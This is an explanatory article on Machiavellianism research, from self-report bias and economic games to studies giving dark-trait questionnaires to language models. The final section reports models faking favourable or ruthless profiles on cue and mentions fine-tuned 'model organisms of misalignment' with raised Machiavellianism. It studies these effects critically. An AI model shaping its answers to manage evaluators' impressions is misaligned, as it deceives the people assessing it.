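The success of Machiavellian leaders seems to depend on skills that the questionnaires don't measure. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* (2022) studied 153 leaders, using ratings from their superiors and subordinates. High scorers who were also politically skilled succeeded at transformational leadership, a style that relies on inspiring others.

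### Why self-reports agree so well

When people report both their own traits and their own misconduct, differences in frankness alone can create a correlation between the two. Suppose two salespeople each lie to a customer once a week. Clara thinks everyone does it and answers questionnaires openly, while David is ashamed and hides it. Clara will score higher on Machiavellianism and report more lies, even though the two behave alike. High scorers do report more lies than other people do, in both diaries and surveys. Some of them probably do lie more, but greater openness about lying would produce the same result.

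Psychologists have tried to detect dishonest answers with "lie scales", which count how often people claim to be implausibly virtuous. Hilbig and colleagues found no relation between these scales and actual dishonesty, so subtracting a lie-scale score would not correct for dishonest answers.

Overlapping questions also inflate the agreement. For example, the Machiavellian Personality Scale has an item about cheating, and the honesty-humility scale has one about whether the person would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught.

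Heck and colleagues checked whether such items explained their results. Modesty, which has little to do with stealing, predicted honest behavior about as well as fairness did (odds ratios of .64 and .63), although each subscale had only two or three items. In half of the studies, at least two weeks passed between the questionnaire and the task, and the link was no weaker in those studies, so people were not just acting to match answers they had recently given. These checks make the link between honesty-humility and behavior more convincing than a typical link between questionnaires, even though it looks smaller.

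Measuring dishonesty by a single act, by contrast, makes its correlation with personality look too small. In the die-roll example with a one in four chance of winning, about 40 percent of those who claim the prize are honest winners. Analysts who treat every claim as a lie will badly underestimate the effect of personality, which is why Heck and colleagues built the chance of winning into their model. Jones and Paulhus avoided this problem by recording each extra flip. But even a perfectly recorded act depends on how closely someone read the instructions, how much they wanted 25 cents that day, and whether they believed the story about the glitch.

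### Adding up many acts

Defenders of personality traits reply that a questionnaire describes a general tendency and should be compared with many acts. If each act correlates with the trait score at $r$, and any two acts correlate with each other at $c$, then the total of $k$ acts correlates with the score at

$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With $r$ = .20 and $c$ = .20, the correlation rises to .29 for three acts and .38 for ten. The correlation rises less when people behave very consistently, because further acts then add little new information. If $c$ is .60, ten acts give a correlation of only .25.

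The reply depends on people behaving somewhat consistently, which early research cast doubt on. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested large numbers of children for lying, cheating and stealing, and concluded that honesty was not a single trait. Jones and Paulhus argue that the data, properly interpreted, show significant agreement between the different kinds of dishonesty.

Newer evidence is clearer for closely similar situations. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat* (Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues, 2024), 1,916 people, apparently the same sample as Hilbig and colleagues', took three tests of dishonesty up to three years apart. In each test, they could earn a bonus by giving a particular answer that nobody could check. The Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* reports that people who lied in one test were likely to lie in the others, and that those high in honesty-humility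 were far less likely to lie repeatedly. Isabel Thielmann, who led the study, warns against generalizing too freely from one kind of situation to another.

These findings support the idea that dishonesty is a lasting tendency, but three similar tests can't show how well a Machiavellianism score predicts years of varied conduct. Researchers would need to observe the same people through many different temptations to find that out. The Polish diary study covered 30 days of ordinary life, but it relied on participants to report their own scheming.

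## Machiavellianism in bargaining and trust games

People who score high on Machiavellianism give strangers less money and repay trust less often than low scorers do, although the differences are small when the money is real. Most of the effect seems to come from D, the tendency that the dark traits share. Unlike the cheating experiments, where someone who misreports a coin toss takes money from a research budget, bargaining games involve another person with interests of their own. A player has to guess what that person will do and decide whether to take advantage of it.

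### The Ten-Dollar Game

Christie and Geis sat three people at a table with ten one-dollar bills. Any two players could take the money if they agreed on how to divide it, and the third would get nothing. Each group had one high, one middle and one low scorer on Machiavellianism.

| Machiavellianism score | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| High | $5.57 |
| Middle | $3.14 |
| Low | $1.29 |

If the trait made no difference, each type of player would average $3.33. The game involves no luck, and no agreement is safe, because the player left out can always offer one of the partners more. If two players settle on $5 each, the third can offer one of them $6 and keep $4. The player who has lost a partner can then make a better offer to someone else. Winning takes persistence and a sense of when to close the deal, and it may help to drop a partner without regret.

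The differences are striking, but the sample was very small, apparently seven groups of three. The game is also weak evidence about exploitation, because a hard bargainer who talks two willing adults into a lopsided deal hasn't betrayed anyone's trust and may not have lied.

The Con Game was a longer contest, again for three players, who moved along a board and could form and break alliances to share the prize points. Each player's cards determined the strength of their position. Everyone could see the cards in some games, but players kept them hidden in others. Players who scored high in Machiavellianism won more points, and their advantage was larger when the cards were hidden, which left more room for bluffing.

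From these and other experiments, Christie and Geis concluded that high scorers gain most when they meet the other person face to face, when the rules are loose enough to allow improvisation, and when the situation stirs emotions that distract others from winning. They called the high scorers' detachment the "cool syndrome". The psychologist James Shepperd cites later work in which high scorers were also more persuasive in bargaining and in mock trials.

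Most later experiments removed all three conditions. Economists prefer games with fixed options, in which strangers make one choice and never meet or talk. Such games can show whether high scorers are more willing to take advantage of a partner, but they leave no opportunity for persuasion.

### The rules of the standard games

Most of the sums below come from *Toward a (more) parsimonious account of the link between 'dark' personality* (Hilbig and Thielmann, 2025).

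In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Here the dictator starts with €30 and a stranger with €10. The dictator can hand over €10, which leaves both with €20, or keep all €30. The stranger can't respond, so fear of the stranger's reaction can't explain a gift.

An ultimatum game gives the other player a veto. A proposer suggests how to divide €40, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer might choose between an even split and one that keeps €32 and offers €8. A responder who cares only about money should accept the €8, but many people would rather lose it than reward an unfair offer. If the responder accepts the unfair split with probability $q$, the proposer can expect $32q$ from it, compared with a nearly certain €20 from the even split. The unfair offer pays only if

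$$32q > 20, \quad\text{that is, } q > .625$$

A selfish proposer who expects many rejections will therefore behave exactly like a generous one.

The trust game has two players, a trustor and a trustee. In the version in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, both start with €3. The trustor can send any part of this to the trustee, in steps of 50 cents, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. If the trustor sends everything, the trustee has €3 + €9 = €12 and can either keep it all or return €6, which doubles both players' money. If the trustor sends nothing, both stay at €3.

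In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get €10 each if both cooperate and €5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets €20 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (€20 instead of €10, or €5 instead of nothing), yet two defectors each get half as much as two cooperators. A public goods game extends this problem to a group. Each member can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who paid nothing.

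### Who repays trust

Machiavellianism combines a low opinion of people with a willingness to exploit them, and the trust game separates the two. A cynical trustor should keep the money, while an exploitative trustee should keep what the trustor sends. Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002), in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, tested whether the Mach-IV predicts either choice.

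One study had two strangers play a simplified trust game once. The first player could end the game with a modest payoff for both or trust the second player, who could then share a larger total or take most of it. For example, ending the game might give each player $10. Sharing might give the first player $15 and the second $25, while taking the money would give the first nothing and the second $40. The second player gains $15 by betraying the first and has no reason to fear revenge because they will not play again.

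Mach-IV scores predicted whether second players repaid trust. More than half of those with low or average scores did, while high scorers overwhelmingly took the money when that paid better. Among first players, high scorers were about as willing as others to offer trust, although they would probably have betrayed it as second players.

This is odd if cynicism about people is central to the trait, but a first player can have several reasons to trust. Some want to increase the total, some enjoy a gamble, and a calculating player may notice that trusting pays on average if enough strangers are honest. In another trust game, played for real money by 80 university students, high and low scorers again did not differ significantly in how much they sent as first players.

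The Mach-IV total may also hide the difference between cynicism and dishonesty. A cynical but honest person would withhold money as the first player, while someone who thinks well of people but lies to them would keep it as the second player. A sample with many people of the second type among its high scorers would produce the 2002 result.

### The results of 60 years of games

One experiment can't show how large an effect is, and many laboratories have given players personality questionnaires. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (2020), combined 770 studies in a meta-analysis. It covers 3,523 correlations between 51 traits and behavior in six games: the five above and the commons dilemma, in which a group draws on a shared resource that slowly recovers. For Machiavellianism, the paper's *Supplemental Materials* give these estimates:

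| Game and role | Samples | People | Correlation with prosocial choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 16 | 4,169 | −.20 | −.28 to −.12 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 6 | 909 | −.04 | −.12 to .05 |
| Ultimatum, responder | 8 | 1,068 | −.02 | −.08 to .05 |
| Trust, first player | 10 | 1,058 | −.16 | −.23 to −.08 |
| Trust, second player | 11 | 867 | −.20 | −.30 to −.11 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 | 847 | −.20 | −.31 to −.08 |
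| Public goods | 10 | 1,140 | −.13 | −.20 to −.06 |

Prosocial choices benefit the other player and include giving, cooperating, and accepting an unfair offer. A negative correlation means that people who score high on Machiavellianism make fewer of them. The estimates are corrected for random error in the questionnaires, which moves them at most .02 further from zero. The commons dilemma had too few samples with Machiavellianism scores for an estimate.

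The 2002 result for second players is supported, although the effect of −.20, or about 60 correct guesses in 100, is more modest than "overwhelmingly" suggests. The result for first players is less well supported, because high scorers sent somewhat less across ten samples. The 2002 experiment may have missed a small difference.

Results also varied more between dictator game studies than chance would explain. The researchers estimate that the true correlation in a new study of that game could plausibly be anywhere from −.41 to .01.

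The correlation was much weaker in games with real payoffs, averaging −.13, than in hypothetical games, where it averaged −.29. The gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for other differences between the studies. A hypothetical game is much like a questionnaire item, so differences in how frankly people answer can inflate the correlation here too, and the figure from paid games is the better guide to how people behave.

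Unpublished results were weaker than published ones (−.12 versus −.20). Hilbig and Thielmann later wrote that publication bias was worse for the dark traits than for any other traits in the meta-analysis. The evidence of this bias is less clear for Machiavellianism, because most of the gap disappeared after the researchers accounted for the type of game and other features, and the rest was within the margin of error.

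People differ consistently in how selfishly they play, but Machiavellianism scores capture only a small part of the difference. Thielmann and colleagues cite retest correlations of around .70 to .80 for behavior in the same game, and correlations of around .40 between behavior in different games. Adding up a person's choices across games raises the correlation with Machiavellianism a little. If each of five games correlates with the score at .20 and the games correlate with each other at .40, the formula for combining acts gives a correlation of .28 between the score and the five-game total.

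Honesty-humility predicted behavior slightly better, at .26 in the dictator game and .22 among trustees in the trust game. Social value orientation also did, at .32 in the dictator game. But researchers usually measure social value orientation by asking people to divide points between themselves and someone else, which is itself a small dictator game, so the measure overlaps with the behavior it is predicting.

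### What a game allows a player to express

Machiavellianism had a clear effect in most of these games but none in the ultimatum game. Thielmann and colleagues explain such patterns by affordances, meaning what a situation allows people to express. A game reveals a trait only if the trait can affect how people choose among its options.

They describe four affordances:

- A player may be able to exploit someone, gaining at that person's expense.
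- A player may be able to return a favor or retaliate for an injury.
- The outcome may depend on what someone else will do, so that trust or distrust matters.
- An immediate gain may conflict with a later one.

The researchers specified in advance which affordances each trait should respond to. They linked psychopathy to all four but Machiavellianism only to exploitation, reasoning that Machiavellians want to earn as much as possible and to come out ahead of others.

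On that account, high scorers should be less generous as dictators, less willing to repay as trustees, and less cooperative in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. The effect should be weaker among proposers, because a greedy offer may be rejected. The account gives no reason to expect an effect among responders, who have nobody to exploit. The results in the table match all of these predictions.

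The results for trustors fit the framework less well. The researchers expected a weaker effect there too, because keeping one's own €3 exploits a partner only slightly, but the correlation of −.16 was stronger than the one for public goods. Distrust may explain this result, since the framework's prediction did not account for Machiavellian cynicism.

Another result runs against the framework. Social dilemmas differ in how sharply the players' interests conflict, and researchers measure this with an index:

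$$K = \frac{R - P}{T - S}$$

$R$ is each player's payoff if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect, while $T$ is what a lone defector gets and $S$ what a lone cooperator gets. In the prisoner's dilemma above, $K$ = (10 − 5)/(20 − 0) = .25. A low $K$ means a strong conflict, so traits linked to exploitation should have their largest effects when $K$ is low. Honesty-humility and social value orientation followed that pattern. Machiavellianism showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −.10 in games with $K$ below .4 and −.22 in the rest. The −.22 comes from only four samples with 408 people, so it may not replicate, but the framework doesn't predict a stronger correlation in those games.

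### D and the separate traits

Hilbig and Thielmann read the meta-analysis as showing little more than that some dark traits sometimes relate to behavior in some games. They thought this was because researchers had relied heavily on games that test exploitation and had studied traits one at a time, without separating out what each trait shares with the others.

Ten studies used eight games and had 10,474 participants in total. Each participant filled in the 70-item questionnaire for the dark factor of personality (D) and the Short Dark Tetrad, and then made one choice in one game. The Short Dark Tetrad has seven items each for Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Four of the games were meant to isolate motives that the usual games mix together.

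In the Uncostly Retaliation Game, a proposer has kept €30 and given the participant €10. The participant can reduce the proposer's share without gaining or losing anything, so greed does not influence the choice. In the Faith Game, the participant can take a guaranteed €20 or let a stranger decide how to divide €60 between them. Taking the €20 shows distrust without exploiting anyone.

The other two are variations on the prisoner's dilemma.

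| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | €10 | €10 | €20 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | €20 | €20 | €10 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | €0 | €5 | €0 |
| Both defect | €5 | €0 | €10 |

Each figure is the player's own payoff. In Chicken, a player can still profit by defecting against a cooperator. But a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, because defecting too would reduce the payoff from €5 to nothing. In the Stag Hunt, exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating, so the only good reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

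People with higher D scores made fewer prosocial choices in every game. On average, the odds of a prosocial choice were .46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in D. If 60 percent of people with an average score make the prosocial choice, about 41 percent of those one standard deviation higher would do so, and about 77 percent of those one standard deviation lower.

The separate traits also predicted selfish choices in 39 of this sample's 40 combinations of trait and study, but less strongly than D did. Their average odds ratio was .63, which would reduce the 60 percent to about 49 percent. When the analysis included D alongside a single trait, the trait's average odds ratio was 1.03, or practically no effect, and in 36 of the 40 combinations the trait no longer predicted selfish play. D remained a significant predictor in all 40, and its average odds ratio did not change.

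Hilbig and Thielmann's explanation is that narcissism and psychopathy scales measure other traits in addition to D, the dark factor of personality. A narcissism scale also measures a wish for admiration, and a psychopathy scale also measures boldness. These traits have little to do with how people treat a stranger in a game, so including them makes the scales' predictions less accurate.

However, D also had the advantage of a longer scale. The researchers measured it with 70 items and each rival trait with seven, and longer scales usually contain less random error. When one analysis includes two overlapping scores, the more precise one tends to account for the effect they share, even if both traits matter equally. Machiavellianism might have kept more of its effect if the researchers had measured it with 70 good items too.

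The large effects were also probably inflated, as Hilbig and Thielmann acknowledge, because every game was hypothetical and no one was paid. Participants came from a website that gives people feedback on their D score, and they described themselves in detail just before they played, so some may have made choices that fitted their description. Hilbig and Thielmann add that the separate traits' effects almost disappeared once D was controlled, even though they were probably inflated to begin with. They also cite earlier work with real consequences, including a dictator game, in which the dark traits again predicted little or nothing beyond D.

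### Who turns down an unfair offer

Researchers have since used these ultimatum game participants as a human benchmark for language models. Their paper describes high-D responders as both more and less likely to accept unfair offers.

In the original study, people with high D scores were less likely to accept an unfair offer and less likely to propose an even split. Hilbig and Thielmann told responders that the proposer wanted to keep €32 and give them €8, and they counted acceptance as the prosocial choice. D lowered the odds of the prosocial choice in every study, and the weakest effect was an odds ratio of .71. Each standard deviation of D therefore cut the odds of accepting, or of offering an even split as proposer, by at least 29 percent.

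A purely greedy person would not reject the offer, because €8 is better than nothing. Rejection does fit the part of D that involves harming others. It costs the responder €8 and the proposer €32, so both end up with nothing instead of the responder getting €24 less than the proposer. High scorers were also more willing to take money from an unfair proposer in the Uncostly Retaliation Game. In the experiments by Moshagen and colleagues, people with high D scores gave up some of their own real money to leave a stranger with less.

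But the responders' choices were hypothetical, so rejecting an offer out of spite lost them no real money, and some high scorers might accept a real €8. The evidence on Machiavellianism in particular is also mixed. Palomaki cites a 1992 study in which high scorers accepted unfair one-time offers more often than others, as one would expect of people who put money before pride. The meta-analysis found no relation (−.02). In Hilbig and Thielmann's sample, high scorers on Machiavellianism accepted less often, but that tendency disappeared after controlling for D. A combination of greed and spite would explain the conflicting results, since greed favors accepting and spite favors rejecting, and the balance between them could change with the stakes.

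The size of the benchmark is also hard to reconcile with the original study. The later paper counts 2,079 proposers and 2,087 responders. Hilbig and Thielmann aimed for about 1,000 people per study, and if two of their studies had included these 4,166 people, the other eight would have averaged fewer than 800, which is below the minimum they had set. The benchmark may include responses collected beyond the published sample. If so, the direction of the effect in the original study would not change, but the published odds ratios might not describe exactly the same people as the benchmark.

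### The case for keeping Machiavellianism separate

Dark trait scores predicted little beyond general selfishness. This fits poorly with theories that give each trait its own way of playing. If Machiavellians were careful strategists and psychopaths were reckless grabbers, their scores should predict different choices in different games. A finding that Machiavellianism predicts keeping a partner's money is therefore weak evidence of scheming, because a psychopathy scale would probably give much the same result. Hilbig and Thielmann conclude that explanations of harmful behavior should begin with D and add a narrower trait only if it improves the prediction.

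There is some evidence that Machiavellianism predicts selfish choices even after controlling for D. It did so in the Faith Game, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, which were three of the four cases where any trait did. The effects were small, with odds ratios of about .80. Hilbig and Thielmann suggest that Machiavellians may be more distrustful than their D scores imply. That would fit the results for the Faith Game and the prisoner's dilemma, but distrust plays no role in Chicken, and Machiavellianism had no extra effect in the Stag Hunt, which tests distrust most directly. With forty tests, about one such result would also be expected by chance.

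A stronger argument is that a single anonymous choice gives a Machiavellian nothing to plan and no reputation to protect. Thielmann and colleagues compared one-shot with repeated games only for traits they had linked to reciprocity or to conflicts between short-term and long-term gain, and Machiavellianism was not among those traits.

Studies that give players a reason to hold back offer more support for the theory. Palomaki cites a 2007 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which high scorers took advantage of others when they had no punishment to fear. Jones and Paulhus's coin-flip study had a similar result. Engelmann's *Anti-Sociality Increases Strategic Game Play* reports more strategic play among people with an antisocial profile, but that profile combines high Machiavellianism with low empathy, trustworthiness and agreeableness, so it may be closer to D than to Machiavellianism alone.

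People can also reach the same D score for different reasons, as they can with the Mach-IV. Suppose Eva enjoys seeing others lose and Frank only wants money. Both exploit strangers and score high on D. If each is offered €8 out of €40, Eva rejects it to punish the proposer and Frank takes it. An employer who wants to know which of them might accept a loss to sabotage a colleague would need a narrower measure than D.

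Machiavellianism, as theory describes it, is closer to Frank. A paid ultimatum game in which responders complete equally long scales for both traits would test whether the questionnaires can identify people like him. If they can, then among responders with the same D score, those higher in Machiavellianism should be more likely to accept the €8. None of Hilbig and Thielmann's hypothetical games showed this pattern, but none let the players talk, whereas the Ten-Dollar Game did.

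## Dark-trait questionnaires answered by language models

Language models' scores on dark-trait questionnaires depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) told seven models to come across as ruthless, and most of the models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 points out of 100. Many models also agree with statements that contradict each other. In GPT-3.5, the three dark traits were almost impossible to tell apart.

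### Giving the SD3 to a model

A person taking the SD3 rates statements such as "Most people can be manipulated" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each trait's score is the average of its nine items. A model can take the test thousands of times, and its answers vary with details that would hardly affect a person. Researchers have to choose the order of the answer options, how many answers to collect, and how to handle refusals.

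Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, presented each statement with the five options in all 120 possible orders. They collected three answers for each order, so every statement's score is an average of 360 answers. A simple program turned the text into numbers, counting a mere repetition of the statement as agreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to avoid stating preferences, so the researchers told them that they were taking a test and had to answer.

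Averaging across option orders keeps any one order from determining the score, but it hides how inconsistent the answers are. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) measured this inconsistency in eight mostly small models in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* Reversing the order of the options changed 66.5 percent of the SD3 answers, and rewording the statements changed 27.3 percent. The models refused 45.7 percent of the items when they could answer freely and 27.7 percent in multiple-choice form, often on the grounds that an AI has no personal traits.

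Lee and colleagues built a replacement called TRAIT. They used GPT-4 to expand the SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire into 8,000 short scenarios, about 1,000 for each of eight traits. In each scenario, someone describes a situation and asks what to do. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, two that fit a person high in the trait and two that fit a person low in it. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how strongly the model favors the high-trait advice.

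Refusals almost disappeared in this format, but reversing the options changed 28.2 percent of the dark-trait answers. In a sample of 200 items, two judges with psychology training could tell high-trait from low-trait advice 97.5 percent of the time. This shows that the advice is recognizable, but not that people with dark traits would choose it.

### Early comparisons with people

Li and colleagues first published their results in 2022 and later added newer models. They compared the models' SD3 scores with averages from ten studies of 7,863 people.

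| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Fourteen of the 15 model scores are above the human average, and Li and colleagues concluded that dark personality patterns are common in language models. But human scores vary a lot, with standard deviations of .61 to .65 on these scales, and only GPT-3's psychopathy score is more than one standard deviation from the human average.

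*Personality testing of Large Language Models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2023) reports different results for seven models, most of them tested in 2024. Four of them, including GPT-4, scored more than one standard deviation below the human average on Machiavellianism, and only Mixtral scored that far above it. GPT-4 scored 2.17 on Machiavellianism, a full point lower than in the earlier study, while its psychopathy score was almost the same (1.84).

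The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-4, and they used different prompts. Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human. Bodroža's team also used a higher human average for Machiavellianism, 3.15, so the score of 3.13 that Li and colleagues found for GPT-3 is above the human average in Li's study but below the one in Bodroža's. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models averaged 2.73 on Machiavellianism before fine-tuning, below both human averages, and fine-tuning raised their scores.

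Training models to be helpful and safe seems to lower their dark-trait scores. On TRAIT, Lee and colleagues found an average score of 9.3 for five models with this training and 27.0 for four without it. This is some evidence that the scores reflect a real difference between models, though that difference could be in which answers they treat as acceptable.

### Looking good and looking bad

Popa and colleagues gave the dark-trait part of TRAIT to DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, LLaMA 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. In the baseline prompt, they promised the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In four other prompts, they described a situation in which a certain impression would be useful, without telling the model how to answer. In two more, they told the models outright what impression to give.

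| Prompt | Situation | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to look good, job | Applying to work at a psychological treatment center | Machiavellianism and narcissism fell in most models, psychopathy in all seven |
| Hint to look good, legal | Court review before a return to society | Mostly smaller falls, with a few rises |
| Hint to look bad, job | Applying to lead a restructuring that will hurt employees | Machiavellianism and narcissism rose in most models; psychopathy was mixed |
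| Hint to look bad, legal | Evaluation that could lead to treatment instead of harsh custody | Mixed |
| Told to look ruthless, job | The same restructuring post | Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 points in most models; psychopathy rose a lot in several |
| Told to look impaired, legal | The same kind of evaluation | Smaller but substantial rises |

At baseline, Machiavellianism was generally the highest of the three traits, and psychopathy was close to zero in most models, so it could not fall much. The exception was Mistral Large 3, whose fairly high psychopathy score dropped sharply under both hints to look good. By contrast, the psychopathy scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 rose slightly in the legal setting.

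Popa and colleagues also compared the answers item by item. If $n_{01}$ answers switch from low-trait to high-trait and $n_{10}$ switch the other way, their index of direction simplifies to

$$Q = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{n_{01} + n_{10} + 1}$$

$Q$ measures how one-sided the changes are, regardless of how many there are. If ten answers out of 1,000 switch upward and none switch downward, $Q$ is 10/11 = .91, even though the score rose by only one percentage point. A large and statistically significant $Q$ can therefore accompany a trivial change, so the changes in percentage points are a better guide to how much a model changed.

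The models produced very dark profiles when explicitly instructed to, so inability does not explain their weaker response to hints. The hints may have been ambiguous, or safety training may have discouraged dark answers unless the prompt clearly called for them. Popa and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

The paper interprets the larger effect in the job setting as sensitivity to context, but the prompts' wording is a simpler explanation. The job prompt asked for a "ruthless strategic profile", which is close to a definition of Machiavellianism. The legal prompt asked the model to appear seriously psychologically impaired, and a person can be impaired without being manipulative or vain. GPT-4.1 also gave no usable answer to 37 to 61 percent of items under some explicit instructions, mainly in the legal setting. Its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases,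 but the items it answered may not be typical.

Each condition had only one wording. Popa and colleagues justified this by citing TRAIT's low sensitivity to paraphrase, but in the detailed results from Lee and colleagues, scores varied widely for one model. Without any persona, GPT-3.5 scored 0.4 and 0.2 on psychopathy under two versions of the instructions and 28.5 under a third, while GPT-4 stayed between 0.1 and 0.5. A rise of more than 70 points is much larger than the variation in GPT-3.5's scores, but some of the smaller shifts under the hints could be due to wording.

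Popa and colleagues cite research in which people also easily adjusted their answers when asked to look good or bad, and in which job applicants exaggerated their conscientiousness and emotional stability. The models' scores mostly moved in the direction expected of people. But the study had no human participants, and TRAIT percentages are not comparable with scores on the questionnaires used in human research, so the study's results can't show whether models distort their answers more than people do.

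The comparison is also questionable because it's unclear whether a model has an honest answer to depart from. A person who fakes does have one, and researchers can look for it by asking friends or observing behavior. Telling a model that its answers are private is itself a prompt, and the answers that follow may be no more sincere than those given to the imaginary employer.

### Three traits that move together

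Lee and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be high or low in particular traits and calculated how its TRAIT scores correlated. They compared these correlations with those from earlier studies of people.

| Pair of traits | GPT-3.5 with persona prompts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism and narcissism | .97 | .25 |
| Machiavellianism and psychopathy | .90 | .31 |
| Narcissism and psychopathy | .95 | .50 |
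| Machiavellianism and agreeableness | −.86 | −.47 |

Machiavellianism and narcissism correlate at .97 in the model, which means they share 94 percent of their variation, compared with about 6 percent in people. Correlations in people vary with the questionnaire, but even the average of .58 that Knitter and colleagues cite for Machiavellianism and psychopathy is far below the model's .90.

The gap between the two scores shows what this does to the claim that they measure separate traits. If both scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $r$, the variance of the difference between them is

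$$\text{Var}(M - N) = 2(1 - r)\,\sigma^2$$

In people, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores correlate at $r$ = .25. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between them has variance $1.5\sigma^2$, so many people score much higher on one trait than the other. For the personas, $r$ = .97 and the variance of the difference is only $0.06\sigma^2$, some of which will be random error. A persona that scores high on Machiavellianism therefore almost always scores high on narcissism too. The three dark-trait scores act like three measurements of one scale that runs from kind to villainous.

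This resembles D, the common core of the dark traits, but in people each trait also has features of its own beyond D. If a persona prompt raises a model's Machiavellianism score and the model then lies more, researchers can't attribute the lying to Machiavellianism in particular, because the prompt has probably raised the other two scores as well.

The near-perfect correlations come from one older model given blunt instructions. Mixing extreme personas widens the range of scores, which inflates correlations, as it would in a human sample made up of very virtuous and very dishonest people. Correlations also do not measure average levels, so two traits can rise and fall together while one stays higher. In the experiments by Popa and colleagues, psychopathy did not always follow the other two traits when the prompts only hinted at the desired impression.

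### Agreeing with opposite statements

A respondent who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether language models answer this consistently on a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They reversed the scores on the opposite items and subtracted the average of these reversed scores from the average score on the ordinary items. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. The average among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got 1.5. GPT-4's result was higher than 89 percent of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

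Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, extended the test to 56 models, including recent commercial ones. They treat each answer as the sum of a trait and a bias toward one end of the scale. Let $\theta$ be the trait level, $b$ the bias and $m$ the midpoint. Apart from random error, the average answers are

$$\text{ordinary items: } \theta + b \qquad\qquad \text{opposite items: } 2m - \theta + b$$

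Respondents' averages on ordinary and opposite items will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. On a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the correlation was −.69 to −.82 in people and +.61 to +.81 in models. Meyer and colleagues convert a correlation $\rho$ into the share of variation due to bias with the formula $(1+\rho)/2$, which gives 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

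The bias sometimes favors the low end of the scale instead of agreement, depending on the model. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but size made little difference among the open models. Some models were also biased when choosing between gambles, favoring an option because of its label or position.

Meyer and colleagues did not test the SD3, but their equation shows how vulnerable it is. Five of the 27 items are reversed, according to *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026). The list of items in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) shows that three of them belong to narcissism and none to Machiavellianism, which leaves two for psychopathy. If a share $p$ of the items is reversed, the expected score is

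$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

The whole bias therefore affects the Machiavellianism score, while five ninths of it affects the psychopathy score and one third affects the narcissism score. A model that answers 4 to every statement scores 4.00 on Machiavellianism, 3.56 on psychopathy and 3.33 on narcissism, whatever the statements are about.

This could explain some of the early alarm. Sühr and colleagues measured 1.5 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a bias $b$ of about .75 because their measure counts the bias twice. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored only .30 above the human average on Machiavellianism, so a much smaller bias would have been enough to produce that difference. However, the two teams used different prompts, and the size of the bias may have differed too. Bias can't fully explain the pattern across traits, because agreeing with everything would put psychopathy scores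 above narcissism scores, but most models score lowest on psychopathy.

Bias also makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues found that the higher the proportion of reversed items, the less a model's answers agreed with one another (a correlation of −.95 across 29 scales and tasks). Cronbach's alpha reached .85 to .96 on scales with few or no reversed items, while agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced scales. A high alpha for the SD3's Machiavellianism items, which are all scored in the same direction, would therefore be weak evidence of a trait.

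### Why the human average may not apply

A model's score can be compared with a human average only if measurement invariance holds, meaning that a person and a model with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer. According to *Position* (2025), if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, assuming they have any.

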